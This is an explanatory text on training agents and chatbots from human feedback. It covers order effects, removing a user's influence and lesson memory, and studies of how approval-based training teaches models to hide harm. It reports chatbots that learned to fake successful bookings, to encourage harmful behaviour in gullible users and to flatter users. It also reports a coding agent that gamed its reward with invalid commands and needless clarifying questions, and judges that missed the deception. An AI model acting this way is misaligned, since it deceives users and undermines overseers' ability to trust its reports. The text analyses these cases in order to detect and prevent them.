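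The robot doesn't have to compare Vera's 10 with Omar's 7, because each limit applies to one person's own scale. But it must still wake Vera twice a week, so an average limit is unsuitable for harms that are unacceptable even once, such as an asthma attack. The limits may also be impossible to meet together. If Omar's penalty for the evening were 8, his limit would require the robot to clean at night at least three times a week, while Vera's would allow at most two. They would then have to agree on new limits or have the robot clean the hall less often.

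## What happens when many users correct the same agent in turn

When a robot learns between reports, each user reacts to behaviour that earlier users have already changed. Suppose Vera complains about the noise for a week, and the robot starts cleaning the hall in the evening. Omar comes home to find that it has moved his shoes, and he complains about that. If Vera had stayed silent, Omar would have had nothing to report. The calculations so far leave out this effect. They treat feedback as a fixed dataset, so the average of sixteen reports from Vera and sixteen from Omar is the same whoever reported first.

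### Why the same route can earn praise or a complaint

Even one person's feedback changes as the agent's behavior changes. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing any green cells. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and the dog behaved accordingly in its first two attempts. In the third attempt, every dog avoided the green cells but took a longer route than necessary. The workers rated each step from −50 to 50.

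The first step of the third attempt was identical for everyone. Workers whose dog had been bad gave it an average of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. Only the difference between the bad dog and the other two was statistically reliable. The workers seem to have rated whether the dog was improving as well as the step itself.

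MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the *advantage function*,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total reward if it follows $\pi$ from state $s$ onward. The difference $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$ measures how much better the action is than what the agent usually does in that state.

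In the rug example, suppose the owner minds one extra move as much as one point of penalty. The direct route then has a total of 25, the corner route 17 and the detour 14, where lower is better. If the robot normally goes straight over the rug, the corner route is an improvement of 8 and the owner praises it. If the robot normally takes the corner route, the difference is 0 and the owner has no reason to comment. If it normally takes the detour, the corner route is worse by 3 and the owner complains.

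The owner's tolerance is the same in all three cases. But a system that treated the first and last reactions as two answers to the same question would estimate a noise variance of 60.5 for this perfectly consistent person. It could also misread the silence in between to mean that the owner doesn't care which route the robot takes.

This may explain some of the inconsistency researchers find in live feedback. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined ratings from 50 people and found that nearly identical behaviour received very different ratings at different moments, though some of that difference may be ordinary noise. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists dependence on the agent's current policy as a separate property of feedback, and notes that researchers generally consider comparisons more stable than absolute ratings. For example, the owner should give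 the same answer in any month when asked whether the corner route is better than the direct one.

An agent can also unlearn good behaviour if it treats relative praise as an absolute score. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with TAMER, an earlier method that fits a reward function to people's ratings. They rewarded a small wheeled robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball. Later they rewarded it once for the same thing, and it drove off. The single reward was much smaller than the earlier total, so it lowered the robot's estimate of how good staying still was.

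Their own method, COACH, avoids this by making an action more likely whenever it receives positive feedback. It taught the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, although the trainer was one of the researchers. But COACH changes the policy directly, so it doesn't produce a separate penalty function that a planner could combine with slack. A system that needs a penalty function has to ask users questions whose answers don't depend on the robot's recent behaviour. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats feedback given relative to the learner's current ability as closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

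### Eleven rounds of live feedback

In the largest of these experiments with real people, Suhr and Artzi (2022, *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*) had crowd workers play a computer game with an agent that moved around a shared 3D world and collected cards. Each worker typed instructions and could press a positive or negative button at any time while the agent carried them out. After each round of games, the researchers trained the agent on all the feedback so far and deployed the new version.

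Old feedback concerned an agent that no longer existed, so they gave each example the weight

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}\right).$$

If the old agent chose an action with probability 0.8 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.2, feedback on that action gets a weight of 0.25. Complaints about an action therefore get less weight as the agent becomes less likely to choose it.

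Over eleven rounds and 46,573 instructions, the share of instructions that the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Suhr and Artzi attribute about a fifth of the total improvement to players learning to give instructions that suited the agent better. When they deployed the first and last agents side by side, without telling players which was which, the first agent carried out 70.4% of instructions correctly and the last 83.6%. The first agent had not changed since round one, so its extra 3.7 points came from changes in the players' instructions. For example, players asked for several cards at once about half as often by the end, perhaps because those instructions were more likely to go wrong.

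The share of actions that drew negative feedback fell from 10.1% to 4.7%, which means that each new round provides fewer examples of what is still wrong. One of the seven kinds of error the researchers tracked, taking an inefficient route, did not become less common, possibly because players saw little reason to object as long as the agent got the card.

A second experiment tested whether the agent could learn as well without the complaints. Several versions of the agent learned over five rounds, and one discarded all negative feedback before training. That version kept up at first but fell behind from about the third round. In the fourth, it carried out 76.8% of instructions correctly, compared with 81.0% for the version that kept all feedback. Complaints made up less than a fifth of the feedback even at the start of the longer experiment, so they helped the agent more than one would expect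 from their number.

Another version started with about a quarter of the usual human demonstrations. Its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 64.2%, but players rated only 2% of its first-round games positively. Most of the benefit of such an agent goes to later users, after early users have put up with its worst behaviour.

Some commercial systems now repeat this cycle within hours. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect feedback on each new version and train the next one every 1.5 to 2 hours, because their training method needs feedback on the current version.

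Suhr and Artzi's players all wanted a high score, and their feedback was about the task rather than side effects. The order of corrections matters more when people want different things.

### Removing one of three users

Sometimes an operator has to undo what one person taught a robot, because that person has moved out, withdrawn consent, or given harmful corrections. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) studies this problem in two simulations. In the first, a robot picks up an object, carries it through a low or a high gap in a wall, and puts it down in a goal area. In the second, a robot arm with three joints lifts an object over a block and places it on a shelf.

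The users were three computer programs with fixed preferences. In the first simulation, user A wanted the robot to take the low gap and put the object down low in the goal area. User B preferred the high gap and a high position, while user C preferred the high gap, a middle position and a slow speed. Each had four sessions, usually in turn, and watched ten attempts per session. After every session, the robot's policy trained on data that came half from the latest session's corrections, a quarter from corrections stored from earlier sessions, and a quarter from the original demonstrations.

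The standard for removing user A is the robot that would exist if A had never taken part. Pathak and Krishna created that robot by rerunning the whole deployment without A. They could do this only because the users are programs, since real people can't go back and correct a different robot for several weeks.

They measured how differently two robots act in the same situations. Training is partly random, so even two reruns without A differ slightly. This difference, the *noise floor*, is about as close as any method can be expected to get to a rerun without A.

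The obvious way to remove A's influence is to delete A's corrections and train the original robot on all the others, mixed together, in one pass. In the first simulation, where users took over control completely, the resulting robot's distance from the standard was 1.30 times the noise floor. One possible reason is that B and C had been correcting a robot that A had influenced. To test this, Pathak and Krishna had every user correct the original robot, which no user had trained, in every session, so that no user's corrections could depend on another's. The distance was again 1.30 times the noise floor.

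The main problem is that one-pass training loses the order of the sessions. Suppose B and C remain and C always comes last. In the rerun without A, half of the final training examples come from C's last session, so C's preferences have the most influence. One-pass training mixes all eight remaining sessions, so C loses this advantage. As expected, one-pass training moved the robot towards whoever came first in each round. When the order was A, B, C, the robot matched A's preferences 25 percentage points more often than the standard did. When Pathak and Krishna reversed the order, it favoured C by 19 points instead. Giving each session the same total weight that it had during the deployment didn't help.

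In *replay*, the operator restores a copy of the robot saved just before A's first session, then repeats every later session except A's in the original order, with the same random seeds. When the corrections were takeovers, this worked as well as training noise allowed, but replaying the same sessions in a shuffled order did not.

Training order also matters in language models. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) trained models on the same stages in different orders, then tried to remove some of what they had learned. The loss of accuracy on mathematics problems varied by more than 20% between orders.

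Replay is correct in the sense that it restores the robot that would have existed without A, but that robot isn't necessarily fair to B and C. It gives the most influence to whoever came last, an aggregation rule that nobody chose. An operator who wanted to give every session equal weight might prefer the one-pass robot, but should then train that way from the start instead of only when somebody leaves.

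Saisubramanian and colleagues' penalty function would avoid this problem if the system refitted its random forest to all the labels each time, because their order would then not matter. What the labels are about would still be a problem. Omar's complaint about his shoes would stay in the data even after the system deleted everything from Vera.

### Why nudges are harder to undo

In a takeover, the user steers the robot until the end of the attempt, so the recorded actions are entirely the user's own. In a partial correction, the user only nudges the robot, and the system records

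$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a^{\text{robot}} + \alpha\,a^{\text{exp}}.$$

Here $a^{\text{robot}}$ is what the robot would have done, $a^{\text{exp}}$ is what the user wanted, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction.

Suppose A has taught the robot to steer downwards at a speed of 1, and B wants it to steer upwards at the same speed. If B's input has a weight of $\alpha = 0.3$, the recorded action is $0.7 \times (-1) + 0.3 \times 1 = -0.4$. B pushed up, but the robot trains on a correction that still points down. Without A's training, if the robot had been heading straight on, the same formula would give +0.3. Deleting A's data doesn't remove the −0.4, because it is stored as B's correction. In a takeover, $\alpha$ is 1, so B's correction is +1 with or without A's training.

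The table compares the two ways of correcting. In the "Independent corrections" test, users always corrected the original robot. The first two columns give the remaining distance from the standard, in thousandths of the unit used for the robot's actions. The last column gives replay's distance as a multiple of its noise floor, so a value near 1 is as good as possible.

| Simulation and correction | One pass | One pass, independent corrections | Replay |
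|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, takeover | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.91 |
| Delivery, nudge of 0.3 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 1.50 |
| Arm, takeover | 7.0 | 5.2 | 0.90 |
| Arm, nudge of 0.3 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 1.69 |

With nudges, making the corrections independent cut the error by at least half, so the removed user's influence on other people's corrections was a large part of the problem. Replay did not work well enough at any nudge strength that Pathak and Krishna tested from 0.2 to 0.6. It worked at 0.8 and above, where little of the robot's own action remains in the record, and at 0.1, probably because the robot learned little from such weak nudges.

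The researchers then tried to repair the record by recalculating each nudge as if the user had been correcting the replayed robot instead of the original one. This requires knowing which action each user wanted, which the researchers knew but an operator wouldn't. For nudges of up to 0.3, the repair removed 43% to 64% of the excess preference for A's habits that remained after replay, but it barely changed the overall distance from the standard. A had also influenced where the robot went, and therefore which situations B and C saw. If the robot had approached the high gap without A, B might have corrected its speed there, but the log has no such correction because B had no reason to make one.

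Other shortcuts made the robot arm fail more often. Training it to fit the removed user's corrections less closely lowered its success rate from 76% to 54%. Deleting a personal add-on model lowered the rate to 2%, because the add-ons had learned to work together.

### Habits that remain after a user leaves

An operator might ignore a harmful user's feedback and let the other users correct the robot arm. Pathak and Krishna tested this with a user H, who wanted the object put down outside the goal area. With H among its three users, the arm succeeded in 33% of attempts, compared with 60% for an arm that had never received H's feedback. After H left, the arm soon put the object outside the goal area less often, because the remaining users corrected this whenever they saw it.

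H's preference for one gap in the wall had a more persistent effect on the delivery robot. All the remaining users preferred the other gap. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the robot used H's preferred gap than a robot that had never interacted with H.

| H's stored corrections | When H left | After 2 rounds | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 66 | 18 | 12 | 10 |
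| Deleted | 66 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Blocking new feedback from H still left 15% of the habit after eight rounds, because the robot kept training on H's stored corrections. Deleting those corrections as well, with nothing else changed, reduced the habit to 2%.

The operator first has to know whom to remove. One way is to replay the log, leaving out one user at a time, and see how much the robot's behaviour changes. With H and two ordinary users, this method identified H as the most influential in 85% to 95% of runs. With six users whose preferences were random, it found the most influential one in only 45% to 50% of runs, compared with 17% for guessing. It ranked all six no better than counting each person's corrections, which needs no training. The true ranking came from a single noisy rerun per user, so these figures may understate how well the method works.

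A user can also be influential without being harmful. H was clearly harmful because the robot failed its task. But Dana, whose asthma makes her object to the disinfectant, might be the most influential user in her office, and that would be no reason to remove her. We can use the log to find who changed the robot, but we need other evidence to judge whether the change was bad.

These results come from simulations with perfectly consistent users, each of whom corrected the robot in only one way. Real people change their minds and mix nudges with takeovers. The policies were small networks with two hidden layers. A user's total effect was only 1 to 1.75 times the noise floor, so the conclusions rest on averages over 10 or 20 runs. Learning from corrections also made the arm worse at its task even without H, reducing its success rate from 92% to 60%. The explanation of why nudges carry other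 people's influence follows from the formula and should apply more widely than the exact figures.

### Lessons stored as text

Many agents built on language models keep the model's weights fixed and write down lessons to look up later. PAHF does this with one user's preferences. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested whether feedback from ordinary work can improve an agent that serves many customers.

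The agents handled 97 simulated banking tasks, each in a conversation with a customer played by another language model. Every agent could search about 700 policy documents. A task succeeded only if the bank's database ended up in the correct state, so an unrequested change would normally make the task fail.

The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the agent remembered nothing between conversations. In the second, it learned after each conversation whether it had succeeded, then wrote its own lesson. After a failure it could record only what to avoid, because it didn't know the right answer. In the third, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure and turned this into a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". The agent attempted each task four times, and it tried every task once before repeating any.

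| Model and feedback | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once | Successes repeated on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 | 61% |
| Mistral Large, verdict only | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
| Mistral Large, verdict and solution | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, verdict and solution | 39.7% | 62 | 83% |

When given solutions, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on its first attempt and 23 on its fourth. A one-word verdict helped much less, because an agent told only that it failed still has to find out what would have worked. Even with solutions, Mistral Large was not very reliable. It repeated 65% of its successes, little more than the 61% it repeated with no memory, when it did so only because some tasks are easier than others.

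Lessons written by one model also helped another. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it read Claude Sonnet 5's lessons, a higher rate than with its own. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 31.4% when it read Mistral Large's. Feedback given to one agent can therefore benefit many others, though a bad lesson could presumably spread in the same way.

Each condition ran only once, the tasks repeated, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. The feedback was also always correct. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that feedback in real use may be late, missing or wrong, but they did not study this.

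Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of such errors in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*. They let agents learn written skills under four kinds of ordinary noise: irrelevant instructions, distracting files, records with about a quarter of their text missing, and outcomes attached to the wrong attempt. They then tested the skills on new tasks. With clean data, learning improved average scores by 2.6 to 6.5 percentage points. With noise, the agents kept only 25.5% to 42.1% of that gain, depending on the type. Attaching an outcome to the wrong attempt is like blaming the wrong push for a mark on the rug, and an agent that writes down the resulting lesson carries the mistake into later tasks. The order of tasks can also matter. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites a study of two memory-based methods whose results varied considerably when the researchers shuffled the tasks.

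Tablan and colleagues' design also leaves out disagreement, since every task has one correct outcome. Their agent is instructed never to contradict or weaken a verified rule. If Omar's feedback produced the rule "when the hall is dirty, clean it at night", Vera's objection could only be added as a separate note. The first user to give feedback would have the advantage, whereas with Pathak and Krishna's robots the last one did. The agent may combine two rules for similar situations if something the customer says or does distinguishes the situations, but it mustn't store customers' names. That restriction makes sense for a bank, but it makes "ask Vera first" hard to write down.

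*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) separates the two kinds of knowledge. The agent uses shared lessons to work out how to do a task and which preferences to check, then looks up those preferences in each user's own memory. A shared lesson could be "check when people are asleep before cleaning", while the hours would come from Vera's notes. This prevents one household's preferences from spreading to another but, like PAHF, it doesn't determine whose notes the agent should follow in a shared hall.

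### Deleting a lesson

An operator can find and delete a note, which looks easier than removing training, but by then the agent may have used the note in summaries and plans. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that deleting a stored record during a session left just as much of the information recoverable as doing nothing. Removing the original text from the agent's sources wasn't enough either. The agent still acted on a withdrawn preference in 80% of episodes, without ever mentioning it. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit in which some deleted information survived in summaries.

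Yao and colleagues' solution resembles replay for robots. The system goes back to just before the information arrived, removes it, and repeats everything that followed. If the information arrived at step 90 of 100, the system repeats 11 steps instead of all 100. In their tests, the result was indistinguishable from restarting the session without the information.

But their standard is easier to meet than Pathak and Krishna's because it assumes that every other message would have stayed the same. If the system removes Vera's request for quiet and replays the session, the replay will still include Omar's complaint about his shoes, even though the robot never moved them this time.

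## How training on user approval can teach an agent to avoid complaints instead of harm

An agent that learns from complaints gets a smaller penalty whenever people complain less, whatever the reason. The expected number of complaints per run is

$$h \times v \times q,$$

where $h$ is the chance that the run does harm, and $v$ and $q$ are again the chances that someone notices it and then reports it. If the box-pushing robot has $h = 0.2$, $v = 0.5$ and $q = 0.2$, it draws 0.02 complaints per run, or one in every fifty runs.

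The robot can halve this by going around the rug more often, which lowers $h$ to 0.1. It can also lower $v$ to 0.25 by crossing the rug under the dining table, where marks are harder to see, or lower $q$ to 0.1 by greeting the owner so cheerfully that complaining feels petty. Each change reduces the penalty equally, but only the first keeps the rug cleaner. Complaints can even fall while harm rises. If the robot dirties the rug twice as often, but in places where the owner notices only one mark in ten, the result is $0.4 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.008$.

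This can happen without the robot intending it, even when the penalty function is kept separate from the task reward. Suppose the state features include whether the owner is at home, and marks lead to a complaint 10% of the time when the owner is in and 2% of the time when the owner is out. With a label of 5 for each complaint, the system learns a penalty of 0.5 per push when the owner is in and 0.1 when the owner is out. The robot will then move its boxes while the owner is out, and the rug will get just as dirty.

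Training on complaints also discourages openness. If a robot sends the owner a photo of every mark, $v$ rises from 0.5 to 1 and complaints double, so training would tend to teach the robot to stop sending photos.

Something similar happened in a commercial product, Cursor's coding agent Composer. Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The developers originally discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failing by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting invalid commands as bad outcomes.

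Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. This avoided some bad edits but made Composer worse at the task, much as the penalty in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment made agents less helpful. The developers noticed because they were tracking how often Composer edited code, and they changed the reward.

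### A chatbot trained on simulated approval

The most detailed experiment on this problem comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which they presented at the AI conference ICLR in 2025. They trained chatbots to please simulated users in four settings:

- In *therapy-talk*, a user describes a harmful temptation, such as gambling or violence, and rates the chatbot highly if it encourages them.
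- In *booking-assistance*, a user asks for a ticket or a table, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- In *action-advice*, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they try it, they enjoy it and tend to give higher ratings afterwards.
- In *political-questions*, a user reveals a political opinion and likes to hear agreement.

Another language model wrote nearly 130,000 opening situations. The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. A language model playing the user rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then updated the chatbot with *Kahneman–Tversky Optimization*, which uses individual good and bad examples and doesn't need pairs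 of answers to the same question. The updated chatbot held the next round of conversations, and the rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved well, except in some of the action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her how to hide it. In the booking task, it claimed failed bookings had gone through, tried to talk users out of booking, or carried on as if no error had occurred. It also left out the risks when users asked for advice, and agreed with even the most extreme political views. Three models from another family, Gemma-2, some larger and some smaller, also became more harmful.

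The false booking confirmations lower $v$, because users who believe they have a ticket have nothing to report until they get to the airport. The therapy conversations are a worse problem for any system that relies on user reports, because the user who is harmed also gives the thumbs-up.

### Two users in a hundred

In the experiments so far, every simulated user rewarded harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" ones, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and others, who rewarded good advice. The chatbot could read background notes that described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on it, and the others as independent.

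Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An agent uses the same ability to learn that Vera minds noise and Omar doesn't. Treating each group the way it likes produces the highest total rating, and 2% of a million conversations still provides 20,000 examples. A small group can also do damage on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a little malicious feedback can plant false information in a model's answers to everyone.

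Average ratings hide the problem. Suppose ordinary users' average rating stays at 8, while the agent learns to tell gameable users what they want to hear, raising their average from 5 to 9. The overall average rises from 7.94 to 8.02, so a developer would see a slight improvement.

Standard tests didn't reveal the harmful behaviour either. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original on two tests of *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter or agree with people, and one test of toxic language. The test questions didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

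Removing words like "gullible" from the notes would not solve this. In further tests, half the users were gameable. When the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. When the opening messages were identical and the notes did not distinguish the two groups, it had to infer from the conversation which users were gameable. It then behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and, by mistake, with 20% of the others, who would not have rewarded the behaviour.

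When the researchers had a chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so its explanations were not a reliable check.

### Why safety data and vetoes fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing examples of harmless behaviour into every round of training. This reduced the harm only slightly, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. In the therapy setting, adding these examples also improved the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests without making it much safer, so a developer relying on those tests would have been falsely reassured.

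They then tried a *veto*, in which another language model, GPT-4o-mini, acted as an outside judge and removed harmful conversations from the training data, however highly the user rated them. In one version, the judge followed a general instruction to spot harm. In another, it followed a list of principles, and in a third, it scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. In a fourth, the researchers kept the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do.

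Vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by casting doubt on their travel plans. The judge was shown that the booking had failed, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception, but it still let many of these conversations through.

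In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. Users probably still preferred the slightly more encouraging replies among those that passed, so training kept reinforcing encouragement. Similarly, removing every run that leaves an obvious stain may not help if the owner still praises the runs that leave a faint one.

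The experiment is strong evidence of how training on this kind of feedback affects a model, but it doesn't show how many people give such feedback or how often real products learn to manipulate people. The researchers decided in advance what the simulated users would reward, and the booking tool always failed. The models were fairly small, and conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The researchers acknowledge these limits and say they aimed to show that the behaviour can emerge. They didn't train on real users because of the cost and the ethical problems.

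### What real people approve of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. A language model looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. The most common severe problem was the risk of false beliefs, which occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In about one in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as several crises at once.

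The researchers also applied this classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user had apparently already adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words or judgements in ways that didn't reflect their own values, and in many of these conversations they expressed regret. Whether users approve of a harmful conversation apparently depends partly on whether they recognise the harm.

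This study can't show that the risky behaviour caused the high ratings, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. The classifier also makes mistakes. An experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2026) comes closer to showing cause and effect. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI advisers with a hidden objective in that experiment raised the odds that participants chose the worse option five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

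But training on approval doesn't always make things worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, which scores replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite the risky behaviour. The model had been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, but choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies made the behaviour neither much more nor much less common.

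### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used the chatbot each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

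The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including changes to memory and the use of newer data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish separate tests of each change, so the incident doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

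*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) isolates the effect better by randomly assigning real users to three versions of a chatbot that gave different weights to the predicted chance of a "Love" reaction. Each version answered at least a million prompts. More weight produced more "Love" reactions, but the version with the most weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily.

OpenAI's pre-release checks of the new GPT-4o failed. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but the test measured thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so it largely repeated the signal that had caused concern. It could not show whether the users' approval was deserved. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the users' reactions were positive.

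Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers, and let behavioural problems block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned to invite some users to try new versions early. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

Waiting longer for a rating should help with failed bookings and regretted messages, because people eventually find out about them. It will help less with false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues found cases in which users had acted on such beliefs, and in most of them the users still held the beliefs and expressed no regret.

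### Inspecting what nobody reported

An agent that learns side-effect penalties from complaints therefore needs a measure of harm that doesn't depend on complaints. With the robot's original figures, 200 of 1,000 runs would dirty the rug, but only 20 would lead to a complaint. Inspecting only those 20 would miss the other 180, which are among the 980 runs without complaints. A random sample of 100 of those 980 runs should contain about 18 that left a mark.

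Suppose complaints then fall by half after an update, and inspectors check 400 random runs before the update and 400 after it. They should find marks in about 80 of the earlier runs. In the later runs, they should find marks in about 40 if the robot has become more careful, but in about 80 if it has only moved the marks under the table. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of 40.

Random inspections are much less useful for rare harms. If one run in 1,000 does damage, it takes about 3,000 inspections to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. To detect rare harms, the system has to inspect runs that look risky or add sensors that record the damage every time.

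Inspections can also give the agent an incentive to admit mistakes. Suppose the robot loses 5 points for each mark it reports, and inspectors check one run in twenty. The penalty for a hidden mark they find must then exceed 100 points for the robot to lose fewer points on average by reporting marks than by hiding them. The required penalty would be somewhat lower if the calculation included complaints about hidden marks.

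But once inspection results affect training, the agent can learn to satisfy the inspector, as the booking chatbot did with the veto. The developers should keep some inspections out of training and use them only to check the results. The agent also mustn't be able to predict which runs they will inspect.

### Comparing groups of users

A random sample can still miss harm to a small group. If 2% of users are gameable, and a chatbot harms 80% of them and nobody else, only 16 conversations in 1,000 will be harmful. Examining 200 conversations from each group would make the difference obvious, but the developers first have to know which groups to compare. That can be hard to work out, as with the chatbot that learned to distinguish users by their favourite colour.

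One alternative is to send the agent two messages that are identical except for one sentence. Jiang and colleagues tested 15 language models this way in 540 customer-service situations. In one, an airline customer asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. One version of the message says that money is extremely tight, and the other says that money is not an issue. The company has secretly instructed the chatbot to promote the option the chatbot would not normally recommend.

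Fourteen of the models followed such instructions, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to support the sale. When the instruction was a plain sales target, the nine open models' rate of exploitative replies was 10.4 percentage points higher if customers mentioned money trouble than if they said the opposite. For distress, the difference was 6.7 points. An overall average would obscure this unequal treatment.

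Recognising exploitation in a single conversation is harder. Jiang and colleagues tested whether automated detectors could tell exploitative sales pitches from ordinary ones, a task where guessing would be right half the time. Detectors trained for this task were right about 79% of the time from the reply alone, and up to 83% with the customer's message as well. General-purpose language models without this training averaged at most 62%, which is discouraging for anyone who plans to use one as a veto.

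The trained detectors also made more mistakes with vulnerable customers, where mistakes matter most. On the open models, they missed 15% to 29% of exploitative pitches to these customers, compared with 8% to 16% for the matched customers. One possible reason is that kind and exploitative replies both mention the customer's trouble. The detectors did even worse on kinds of vulnerability they had not been trained on.

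Even a fairly accurate detector produces many false alarms when harm is rare. If one conversation in 100 is harmful and the detector correctly classifies 80% of both harmful and harmless conversations, only about 4% of the conversations it flags will be harmful. Such a detector is better suited to choosing conversations for people to review than to deciding on a penalty by itself.

These chatbots were explicitly instructed to sell and had not learned the behaviour from approval, and the customers were invented. The study therefore supports using matched messages to find unequal treatment, but it doesn't test whether using them during training would prevent it. It also measures only what chatbots say. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both what models said and how it affected people in the United States, Britain and India.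 According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, how often a model tried to manipulate people did not reliably predict how well it succeeded.

### Why user feedback is still worth training on

Users can judge things that no inspector or simulator can, such as whether a piece of code does what they had in mind. Jackson and colleagues argue that the person is the hardest part of a coding environment to simulate, so training on real reactions removes a major source of error. In tests on users, their method increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the project by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Fewer complaints alone could mean that mistakes were better hidden. The increase in surviving edits makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a security weakness that nobody notices also stays in the project.

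They also argue that real users are hard to fool, so every attempt to exploit the reward is in effect a bug report. This argument is good when a fault stops people from getting their work done, but much weaker for the therapy chatbot, whose users were delighted with it, or for harm to someone who never uses the agent.

Discarding negative feedback would also be a mistake. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down a useful sign that something went wrong, and Suhr and Artzi's game-playing agent learned less well without it. Replacing users with paid raters would not remove the problem, because raters also overlook things and can be misled. But Williams and colleagues point out that the model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can't tailor its behaviour to that person's weaknesses.

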